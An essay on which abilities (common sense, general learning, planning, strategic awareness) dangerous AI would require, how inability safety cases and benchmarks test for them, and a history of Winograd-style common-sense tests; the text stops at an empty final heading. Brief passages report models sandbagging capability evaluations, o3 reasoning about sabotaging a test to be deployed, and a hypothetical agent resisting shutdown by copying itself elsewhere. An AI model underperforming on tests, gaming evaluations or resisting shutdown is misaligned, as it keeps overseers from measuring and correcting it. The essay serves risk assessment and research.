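# Common sense, general learning and flexible planning as prerequisites for dangerous AI: how to test for them and what they say about timelines

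## The claim that dangerous AI needs certain abilities first

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence depend on the claim that an AI system must have certain abilities before it can cause certain harms. The abilities that such an argument requires are its *prerequisite capabilities*. The most common are common-sense reasoning, general learning and flexible planning. For example, a system has to be able to plan to carry out a plot, and without learning it will get stuck at the first thing its makers did not foresee. Anyone who wants to know how near the danger is therefore has to find out how near these abilities are, or how much of them exists already.

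Most of the systems in question run on a *language model*, a very large neural network that developers train to predict the next word of a text and then train further to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. By itself, a language model only produces output for someone to read. To do more, it needs a *harness*, software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable* (June 2026) gives the company's own program Claude Code as an example. Model and harness together make an *agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and observing the results. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) uses the word more broadly, for anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats. The narrower sense is the useful one for questions of risk because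 it excludes such harmless devices.

Yudkowsky (2017) gave a very simple version of this argument in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*. People probably need not worry about an AI stopping them from pressing its off-switch until the AI knows that it has an off-switch and that pressing it would keep the AI from its other goals. More generally, if a kind of harm requires an ability that no current system has, that harm is not yet possible, and the arrival of that ability is what to watch for.

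Developers can use the reassuring half of this claim to justify releasing a system. A *safety case* is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system will probably do no serious harm in the setting where its developers want to use it. One way to build a safety case is to argue that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this the "inability argument", and expected developers to rely mostly on it until systems grew stronger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the same argument.

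### What counts as superhuman risk

H could stand for almost any harm, but here it means superhuman risk, the danger from a system that outperforms people and works against their interests so capably that they cannot easily stop it. This excludes misuse of weaker tools, such as a fraudster having a chatbot write scam emails, because the fraudster supplies the goal and the plan. It also excludes ordinary malfunctions, such as a coding assistant deleting the wrong folder, because the owner can restore the folder and switch the assistant off. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's version, in which the system beats the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

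Russell argues that the scenario requires only a highly competent machine and humans who cannot specify completely and correctly what they want. The machine does not have to develop desires of its own. It pursues the slightly wrong objective it was given and takes steps to make sure that nobody interferes.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report covers these scenarios in its chapter on malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, but stresses that loss of control would require far greater capabilities than today's unwanted behaviour does, and that the system would have to use them in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight.

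Showing that AI lacks the abilities needed for superhuman risk does very little to rule out misuse, because a person who misuses a tool supplies whatever abilities it lacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues recount, tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That concern is compatible with their judgement that systems of that period fell well short of what loss of control would require.

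### The three abilities

*Common-sense reasoning* means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, people and events that nearly all adults draw without training. For example, nearly anyone who hears that a woman put an open cup of coffee in her handbag and ran for the bus will conclude that the coffee spilled in the bag.

*General learning* means acquiring skill at unfamiliar tasks from little experience, across many domains. Within a week and without special preparation, a new employee may learn an unfamiliar booking system, the house rules on refunds and the card game that colleagues play at lunch. Russell bases his idea of general-purpose AI on this ability. Such a system could quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans can.

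*Flexible planning* means choosing steps towards a goal and revising them when the situation isn't as expected. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) gives an example of an AI model doing this. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's Milan library in 3D. When the model couldn't find a floor plan, it worked out the layout of the rooms from a dozen videos, photographs of each bookcase and two library catalogues. It could fill about 5,000 of the 27,000 places on the shelves with books it recognised, and it labelled each book as certain, a guess or unknown.

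Four years earlier, this would have seemed a long way off. In 2022 Russell wrote that general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs in language understanding, in decision-making over long timescales and in the cumulative use of knowledge in learning. These are close to the three abilities above. He called AI's language understanding at the time brittle and often parrot-like, and he thought nobody could predict when the breakthroughs would come. On that evidence, it was reasonable to believe that "no current system has A".

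### Where the argument can fail

The argument has three premises: dangerous AI needs certain abilities, current systems lack them, and people would notice if a system gained them. The third is easy to overlook because the first two are enough to conclude that current systems aren't dangerous. But the advice to watch for these abilities is useless if they can appear unnoticed.

An ability is *necessary* for a harm if the harm cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if the ability alone causes the harm. Fuel, for example, is necessary for a petrol car to drive off but not sufficient, because the car also needs a driver. Bengio and colleagues name two conditions for superhuman risk besides capability. The system must have a propensity to use its abilities harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, with access to important systems and permission to act on them.

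Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write a similar decomposition as a product of probabilities. "Scheming" is their word for a system's covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

The upright bar means "given that". If P(can scheme) is one in a thousand, the product cannot exceed one in a thousand, whatever the other two terms are. Arguments from inability are attractive because they limit the risk without requiring anyone to know what the system "wants". Once P(can scheme) approaches one, it no longer limits the product, and the risk depends on the remaining terms. Balesni and colleagues thought the science of alignment was too young to support a core safety argument based on P(will scheme | can scheme).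 They also warned that any numbers put into the formula would very likely be miscalibrated, so it is more useful for sorting arguments than for calculating risk.

An ability is not necessary for a harm that can come about another way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, police forces may replace their own checks with biased facial recognition, or automated selection of online content may shape how people form their view of the world. Neither requires a machine that plans. This does not refute the claim about superhuman risk, since Bengio and colleagues treat such "passive" loss of control as a separate scenario. But the claim holds only for a narrowly stated H, so anyone who hears "not yet possible" should ask exactly what is not yet possible.

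*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that humans might deliberately release highly agentic systems. Such a system would not need the ability to escape, though it would presumably still need to plan and learn. Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree on which combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require.

Researchers usually test whether A is absent with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that is used to compare systems. A score is hard to interpret without a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. A score of 60 per cent is poor if ordinary people get 95 per cent, but remarkable if specialists get 40 per cent. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Scores can also overstate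 an ability because of *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in a system's training data, which means the system has in effect already seen the questions. A poor harness can make scores understate an ability, because a model without a place to keep notes may fail a long task that it could otherwise finish.

The second kind of error is the dangerous one when the claim is that an ability is absent. Clymer and colleagues argue that an inability argument therefore needs more than a failed test. A red team, a group of testers who play the adversary, first works out how users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks, which are easier than the real strategies, so that a system that fails the tasks could not carry out the strategies either. The system must fail even after developers train it specifically to succeed,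 for instance on human demonstrations, and there must be reason to think that this training would have brought out the ability if it were there. The inability has to last for as long as the system is in use, even as it learns and other people modify it. Finally, the red team must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and the AI systems are. Clymer and colleagues single out this last requirement as difficult, partly because testers are unlikely to find the best harness for any given task.

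A system's good behaviour does not show that it lacks dangerous abilities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same type of argument for a system that is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies it and for a system whose training makes it refuse forbidden requests. But a model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one, in which case the premise that it lacks the ability is false.

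Even a correct finding that AI lacks an ability can soon be out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not work autonomously for long, and that they failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In programming, agents could reliably complete tasks that take a person about half an hour. By June Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 as a model that, in a suitable harness, can work for days at a time, plan across stages and check its own work. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because a model can work for days without reliably finishing its tasks. But anyone who had concluded in February that agents lacked this ability needed to reassess that conclusion four months later.

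People might not notice A arriving, partly because AI abilities are so uneven. Russell points out that a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while the reverse is true of a chess program, so there will be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". When an ability develops by degrees, and at different times in different kinds of work, nobody will be alerted to it unless someone has decided beforehand how much of it counts. It may also arrive between tests, when somebody builds a better harness for a model that testers have already approved.

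The more troubling reason is that test results may mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when given information that high scores would trigger restrictions. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning about whether to "purposely sabotage" its performance so that it would be deployed. Models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until a model is in use.

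Detection is still possible, because the abilities that make up H can appear separately. Researchers already look for systems that copy themselves to new machines or resist shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such findings as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. Tracking the components gives some chance of warning, and a better chance than waiting for all of them to appear together.

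### The abilities in December 2026

The premise that AI lacks these abilities is now the weakest of the three, at least when stated bluntly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model with different safeguards. In testing before release, the model settled two open questions about the physics of black holes, designed three electronic devices that worked, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In September, Mollick found that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks' worth of human work "when properly guided and harnessed", which still leaves a good deal to the human. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newer model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most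 intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He still finds important areas in which it falls well behind people, but simple errors and invented facts no longer account for these gaps, and he finds them harder to describe than before. Machines now have common-sense reasoning, general learning and flexible planning to some degree, but how fully and how reliably is still an open question.

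## Deriving the list of abilities from the arguments about risk

Common-sense reasoning, general learning and flexible planning often appear in arguments about dangerous AI, but an argument can mention an ability without requiring it. To find out which abilities an argument requires, one can write out a path to the harm step by step, identify the ability each step seems to require, and look for a way to complete the step without it. If nobody finds one, the ability stays on the list.

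Suppose that several paths lead to the same harm, and that A₁ is the set of abilities that one path requires, A₂ the set that another requires, and so on. The abilities necessary for the harm are those that all n paths require:

necessary abilities = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

The intersection (∩) contains only what the sets have in common, so a newly discovered path can shorten the list but never lengthen it. If somebody finds a path that involves no planning, planning is not necessary for the harm, although it may still be necessary for the most likely path. Nobody can be sure of having found every path, so any claim that an ability is necessary is provisional.

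### A system that resists being switched off

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database by Monday. On Saturday evening an engineer sees errors in the records and decides to stop the agent, and the agent prevents this in order to meet the deadline. For that to happen:

1. The agent must be pursuing an objective that a shutdown would defeat.
2. It must have the information that it is a program on a computer and that people can turn it off.
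3. It must work out that a program that is off will not move any records.
4. It must predict that the engineer is about to turn it off.
5. It must find something that would prevent this, such as starting a copy of itself on another machine.
6. It must do it, and try something else when the engineer finds the copy.

In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, Yudkowsky reduces such a path to two abilities. One is *strategic awareness*, a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people and resources. The other is *cross-domain consequentialism*, reasoning backwards from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, even when the steps belong to different fields. A system that wanted to escape by making its memory chips imitate a mobile phone signal would have to connect facts about its own hardware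 with facts about phones, the Internet and the people who might notice. Animals lack this ability. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure.

The agent uses the three familiar abilities at different points. It needs common sense to see that a switched-off machine does nothing, and to guess why an engineer who has just found errors is opening the control panel. It needs planning to find a countermeasure, and to find another if the first one fails. It needs learning if it has never dealt with the company's other machines and has to find out how they work.

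Of the three abilities, learning is the easiest to remove from the list by counterexample. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* gives three ways a system could come to understand its own situation: its programmers could teach it the relevant facts, it could be general enough to learn them unaided, or it could be so good at improving itself that it became general enough. Only the second requires general learning from the start. A language model can also pick up the facts from its training text, which contains plenty about computers and off-switches, and then it would not have to learn them later.

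The argument for risk is harder to make without planning, but Russell has suggested a way. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he said in November 2026 that AI is picking up a survival instinct from the humans it learns from. If so, a model might resist shutdown because the people in its training text resist death, without calculating that a shutdown would defeat its objective. The resistance would be more like a reflex. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the example of pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which people do without making a plan.

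Even common sense is unnecessary if any resistance to shutdown counts as harm. Many servers run a small "watchdog" program that restarts another program whenever it stops. The watchdog resists shutdown in a sense, though it has no common sense, learns nothing and makes no plans. But an administrator can remove it in a minute. The three abilities become necessary only when the harm is resistance that competent people cannot overcome, because the system then has to cope with whatever they try next. An inherited survival instinct could explain why a system starts to resist, but not how it keeps people from shutting it down.

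Some ways of blocking the path don't change the system's abilities. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about the book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes building machines without a fixed objective. A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because the person reaching for the switch probably knows about something bad that the machine has missed. The description of the path should include the system's objective, but the objective is not an ability, so no test of ability will detect it.

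Finally, people may be unable to switch a system off even though it does nothing to stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. A hospital that has replaced its scheduling staff with software could be in this position even if the software had no abilities beyond those needed for scheduling.

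### The published lists

Russell's list comes from the same interview, where he was asked what was missing for human-level AI. He named four abilities that nobody could yet build into a system: really understanding human language, accumulating concepts and theories instead of learning everything from scratch, reasoning and planning over long time scales, and directing its own thinking toward what is useful. *Human Compatible* treats language together with common sense, because a reader without everyday knowledge can't work out what most sentences mean.

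Russell considered long-range planning the most important of the four. The Go program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor control decisions. People manage this by planning at many levels at once, from small movements of the steering wheel to a week's project and a career. Russell thought machines mostly could not create such levels or move between them. He also warned against being reassured by the length of the list. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said it was impossible to extract energy from atoms, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

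Yudkowsky's list on Arbital is much longer and has a different purpose, which is to identify the level of ability at which each problem of AI alignment begins. Besides strategic awareness and consequentialism, it includes general intelligence (the ability to learn new domains), modelling human minds, programming, self-improvement and "pivotal material capabilities" such as a strong mastery of biology. He does not claim that a dangerous system must have every ability on the list. For instance, a system that models its programmers well may learn to deceive them even if it cannot improve itself.

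The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a third approach in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. These are tasks at which a system might greatly outperform everyone else, and Bostrom does not specify which mental faculties they depend on. He thought a system good enough at amplifying its own intelligence could make itself good at the other five.

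Carlsmith's definitions are the most useful for judging a particular system. He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Besides scientific research and persuasion, Carlsmith's examples include engineering, hacking, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can meet this condition.
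- **Agentic planning.** The system uses a picture of how the world works to choose steps that serve its objectives, and then carries those steps out.
- **Strategic awareness.** The picture it plans with is broad and accurate enough to predict what would follow if the system gained power over people and its surroundings, and kept it.

The game-playing program MuZero counts as an agentic planner because it learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. It lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the game. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model an agentic planner, because an agentic planner uses plans to choose actions that promote its own objectives. As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith asks whether a system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop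 people from turning it off. Current language models can discuss both questions at length. It is harder to establish whether they use the answers when they act, as OpenAI's o3 seemed to do when it produced reasoning about sabotaging a test in order to be deployed.

Carlsmith does not require the system to modify itself or keep learning after deployment. He complains that the usual contrast between general and narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. He also says that his conditions lean towards "necessary" rather than "sufficient", and that he has not heard of a good threshold that is both.

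*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) uses a related set of preconditions: high capability, the consistent pursuit of goals over long periods, and situational awareness. Situational awareness is narrower than strategic awareness. It means that a system has information about being an AI and about whether it is in training or in use. A system could have this information but very little about how governments or markets work.

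Hadshar also shows how people can use prerequisites to defend an argument against contrary evidence. In 2023 she found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' intentions, and one explanation was that systems were not yet capable or goal-directed enough. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that power-seeking should start to appear as systems gain the missing abilities. If systems gain them and still do not seek power, the argument loses some of its support.

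The roboticist Rodney Brooks distrusted lists of faculties and proposed jobs as tests instead. His essay series *Steps Toward Super Intelligence* (2018) describes two. An elder care worker is a robot that helps an old person live at home, which takes physical dexterity and an understanding of what the person wants. A services logistics planner designs complicated operations such as a dialysis ward, including the flow of patients, staff and supplies. Each job requires several abilities to work together, so a system cannot pass by excelling at only one. But Brooks wanted to measure progress towards useful general intelligence rather than risk. A list of abilities derived from the database agent example would omit dexterity, because the agent does not need hands to start a copy of itself.

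The table compares the lists. "Implied" means the author does not list the ability, but the listed items are hard to imagine without it.

| Ability | Russell, 2019 | Arbital | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | Named, with language | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| General learning | Named, as cumulative learning | Named | Replaced by intelligence amplification | Not required after training | Implied |
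| Planning | Named, over long time scales | Named, as consequentialism | Named, as strategizing | Named | Implied by the planner's job |
| Strategic awareness | No | Named | Implied | Named | No |
| Understanding or influencing people | No | Named | Named | An example of advanced capability | Implied by the carer's job |
| Improving itself | No | Named | Named | Not required | No |
| Managing its own thinking | Named | No | No | No | No |
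| Physical dexterity | No | No | No | No | Implied by the carer's job |

Planning has the broadest support. Common sense is on every list in some form, but only Russell names it, probably because the others assume that any system capable enough to worry them would have it. The case for general learning is weaker than its prominence suggests. It is an important way to acquire the other abilities, but a system that already had them could be dangerous without it, at least until it encountered something unfamiliar. Tests for the usual trio of common sense, general learning and planning should also cover strategic awareness, because the off-switch path depends on it and both Yudkowsky and Carlsmith treat it as central.

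### Russell's position in 2026

Russell still believes that important breakthroughs are missing, but he now argues for this differently. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February podcast, reports that he thinks artificial general intelligence is several major breakthroughs away and that developers have hidden the limits of their approach only by making everything bigger. Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* quotes him telling reporters that he had "never really bought into this scaling argument".

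Russell's main objection is that developers train circuits when they should be building programs. A neural network is a circuit in the sense that each input passes through a fixed number of layers, with connection strengths set during training. A program can repeat a step as often as the problem requires, and Russell considers programs far more expressive. He also says that a human can learn some things from four or five examples, while current AI might need four or five billion.

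The complaint about examples clearly comes from the item on cumulative learning in his older list. The podcast summary does not repeat the rest of that list, so it is not evidence that he still stands by all four items.

The argument about circuits is weaker against agents than against bare language models. A harness is a program that can call the model thousands of times, store intermediate results and run code the model has written, so the combined system can repeat a step as often as needed. The argument about examples is more serious, since nobody can supply four billion examples of a situation that has never occurred. But it concerns how much it takes to acquire an ability, and a developer with enough money and data may acquire the ability anyway. Russell was speaking before most of the year's models appeared. The item on long-range planning looks less secure after Claude's 30 hours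 of work on Fermat's Last Theorem, although that is still a long way from planning a career.

Russell does not recommend waiting, even though breakthroughs are still missing. In a January 2026 interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, he says that companies on the way to general or superhuman AI should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people. He concedes that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

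### Finding the abilities on which others depend

A list does not show which abilities make others possible. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a three-step method for working this out. They call the abilities they are looking for "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

To collect milestones, researchers choose an event they want to anticipate and ask experts what stands in the way. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines seem to lack. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly for the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because nobody has expertise in that. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. If experts say that models forget what they learned yesterday,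 the milestone is a model that remembers it.

**Drawing a causal graph.** The experts then connect the milestones with arrows on a diagram. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B or, if the experts choose a stronger meaning, that B is impossible without A. They may draw individual graphs and merge them after a discussion, or draw one together and vote where they cannot agree. The graph is meant to make explicit the assumptions about dependencies that researchers already rely on when they decide what to work on.

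A milestone qualifies as a canary, or early warning sign, if many arrows lead out of it in the causal graph, or if it is a bottleneck, the only way to reach something important. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low bar, because watching a few milestones that turn out not to matter does less harm than missing one that does.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience about what held current AI methods back. They used the answers to draw a graph and pick three candidates.

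One was the ability to represent the parts of a situation separately and recombine them, as a reader must do to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation depended on it. Another was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it, which they expected to make continual learning possible. The third was the ability to use concepts for things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. In their graph, this ability depends on handling abstract concepts and supports reasoning about causes.

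These results deserve less weight than the method. The experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, and they say the graph is far from definitive. Adding a single overlooked arrow can turn an unremarkable milestone into a canary. The graph also shows milestones toward economically useful intelligence, and a milestone on that path may have little to do with resisting shutdown.

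The distinction between many arrows and a bottleneck still helps in judging necessity, because an ability can be worth watching without being necessary. In a graph of the off-switch path, general learning would have many outgoing arrows, to strategic awareness, to programming and to an understanding of people. Progress on it would be a good early warning, but it would not be a bottleneck, because programmers can supply the same knowledge directly. Strategic awareness comes closer to being a bottleneck, since the path passes through it whenever the system resists *because* a shutdown would defeat its goal. Cremer and Whittlestone also point out that a warning helps only if some time passes before the next milestone is reached, and their graph does not show these intervals.

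### Superhuman services without an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler challenged the assumption that superhuman AI will be an agent. AI research and development consists of tasks such as writing code and testing designs, and AI systems can take over more and more of them. Drexler argued that this could produce a growing range of services, each of which does a limited job for a customer and then stops. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services on demand, without any of them pursuing a long-term objective of its own.

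On this view, the AI industry as a whole has the ability to learn generally. When an unfamiliar task comes up, the development process produces a system that can do it, so a tester who examined each product separately would never find the ability. AI systems wouldn't need to plan flexibly across many fields, because people could request the results they wanted one by one. If Drexler is right, AI could become superhuman at science without creating the risk that a system would stop people from switching it off.

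Carlsmith accepts much of this, agreeing that translating languages or classifying proteins does not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, that specialised systems have advantages, and that the danger itself gives developers a reason to prefer them. But he replies that services that do not plan individually may together behave as an agentic planner, for example if one proposes steps, another carries them out and a third compares the result with the goal. He also thinks developers may have reasons to build planners on purpose, mainly because planners are useful.

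Events so far support Carlsmith on this last point. Companies now sell general models in harnesses that let them work towards a goal for days, because customers would rather hand over a whole project than request each part separately. Drexler's argument still shows that superhuman performance does not logically require an agent, but it gives little reassurance when the industry builds agents anyway.

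### Danger before human-level generality

Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about AI safety, argues in the essay *Let's talk about uncontrollable AI* (2022) that an AI could escape human control before it matches people at everything. It would only have to be better than people at the skills that decide a struggle for control, such as manipulating people or breaking into computers.

Some of Yudkowsky's list supports this. He writes on Arbital that a system able to design proteins and solve engineering problems well enough to develop molecular nanotechnology would already have potentially decisive capabilities, regardless of its other abilities. Anyone who treated human-level generality as the warning sign would miss such a system.

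The best reply is that a struggle for control has no fixed rules. A chess program can be superhuman and narrow because its opponent can only move chess pieces. The engineer who wants to stop the database agent can unplug a machine, phone a colleague or restore last week's backup, so an agent with only a few brilliant skills would soon face something those skills didn't cover. Yudkowsky himself thinks planning across real-world domains probably requires generality.

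That reply justifies requiring the three abilities, but not requiring them at human level in every domain. A system needs enough common sense and flexibility to deal with opponents who improvise, but it can still be poor at many things that people do well. Carlsmith's threshold already allows for this, since he requires superhuman performance only at *some* tasks that bring power. Von Wendt's objection therefore applies mainly to the claim that AI cannot be dangerous until it is as general as a human.

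### Why intelligence alone is not enough

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, object to the habit of inferring danger from intelligence. A system can excel at mathematics and have little influence outside the room where people use it. For a system that acts on its own, they write the potential for consequential action as a function of five things:

potential = g(capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence)

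In the database example, autonomy is how much the agent may do without the engineer's approval. Access covers the machines and passwords it can use, and persistence is whether it keeps running through Sunday. Strategic competence means anticipating how people will respond and adjusting plans to match, so it overlaps with flexible planning and strategic awareness. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the function g unspecified and do not claim that every factor must be high. For example, a single action can do lasting damage without any persistence. For misalignment to cause harm, the system must also behave in ways its developers did not intend, and the safeguards must fail.

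Two copies of one model can therefore carry very different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other has access to a power company's network, even though both would get the same benchmark score. Carlsmith similarly observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

However, a sufficiently capable system might obtain the other factors for itself. Yudkowsky suggests that a strongly superhuman AI might talk its way out of confinement or turn $1,000 into a fortune on the stock market within a month. Access and money would then result from intelligence, and listing them as separate requirements would be falsely reassuring. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that some deployments may let a system acquire more resources, and conclude that restrictions must be enforced continuously.

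Which side is right depends on how capable the system is. For a system that cannot yet get past competent security staff, access is a separate requirement, and withholding it works. That protection weakens as the system gets better at persuasion and hacking. It also weakens when operators grant broad access for convenience, whatever the system's abilities.

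## Testing for common-sense reasoning

Common sense is on nearly every list of prerequisites, at least implicitly, and for most of AI's history, researchers thought it was the hardest ability to give a machine. In *Programs with Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1960) observed that programs were starting to solve problems that require high intelligence in people, but none could do simple verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. To close this gap, he proposed the "advice taker", a program that would store facts as sentences in formal logic, deduce further sentences from them, and carry out any instruction it deduced. In his example, a man is at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to get to the airport. From general facts about walking and driving, the program should deduce that he has to walk to the car and then drive.

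Somebody first has to write down those general facts, and there are a great many. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a knowledge base whose staff wrote everyday facts and rules by hand in a logical language. Over the following decades they entered millions, but Cyc never acquired the common sense of an ordinary adult. A program of this kind must also translate ordinary sentences into logic and find the few relevant facts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a logic-based program that solved 84.2 per cent of a set of common-sense questions when people did the translating and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software processed the sentences.

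### A test that turns on one word

Those questions were *Winograd schemas*, which take their name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding. Hector Levesque, another AI researcher, proposed them as a test in 2010. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The best-known pair begins:

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large."

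Here "it" means the trophy. The other sentence differs by one word, and now "it" means the suitcase:

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small."

Most readers don't notice the ambiguity, because they know how objects fit into containers. A program without that knowledge might use a shortcut, such as always choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun. It would choose the suitcase both times and be right once. Relying on any other cue that the two sentences share, such as their grammar or how often people write about trophies, would also produce the same answer twice and be right once. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program that relies on shared cues should average 50 per cent.

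The changed word must not give the answer away either. Levesque's rules exclude a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. They also exclude one about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" is going fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

Few sentences meet all these conditions. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three schemas an hour. But other researchers later found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to resolve because people repair roofs much more often than trees.

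### How language models reached human scores

At the only public competition, in 2016, the best of six programs solved 58 per cent of 60 related pronoun problems. Kocijan and colleagues report that a language model reached 72.5 per cent on the 273 sentences in May 2019, and another reached 90.1 per cent that November. People had scored 86.5 and 92.1 per cent in two studies that used all or part of the same set.

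Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that the models were exploiting cues that the experts had overlooked, and built a larger test to find out. They paid online workers to write 77,000 questions in pairs. Other workers checked the questions, and 53,000 survived. An algorithm called AfLite then looked for cues that people could not see:

1. A language model called RoBERTa converted each question into a list of numbers.
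2. Sixty-four very simple classifiers, each trained on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, tried to predict the correct option from these numbers.
3. If at least 75 per cent of the predictions for a question were right, it was a candidate for removal, because such simple classifiers were presumably relying on a cue.
4. The algorithm removed up to 500 of the most predictable questions and started again, until too few were left to remove.

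The filtering removed one pair of questions about a monkey that loved its balls and ignored its blocks because "he found them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can answer both by matching the pleasant word with "loved" and the unpleasant one with "ignored", without knowing what a monkey does with a ball. After the filtering, 12,282 questions remained.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) uses a different task, in which the system reads the beginning of a passage and chooses the most plausible of four endings. The researchers built it because a language model called BERT had almost matched people on an earlier version, SWAG. BERT scored 86.7 per cent on SWAG, and still scored 74.8 per cent when the researchers deleted the beginnings. Something in the false endings, which a weaker language model had written, let BERT recognise them without the beginnings.

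The new test combined real passages from video captions and how-to articles with false endings written by a stronger model. BERT classified endings as real or false, and the procedure replaced the false ones it caught most easily. Human checkers then removed any false endings that were plausible.

| Test | People | Best system at launch | Later system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas, 273 sentences | 86.5% and 92.1% | About 50% | 90.1% (2019) |
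| WinoGrande | 94.0% | 79.1% | 91.3% (2021) |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 47.3% | 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) |

The human figure for HellaSwag is the majority vote of five people, so one person would probably score lower. None of these tests can still separate the best models, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI progress is outpacing the tests meant to measure it across the field. HellaSwag is now used mostly as a routine check on small models.

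### What the scores did not establish

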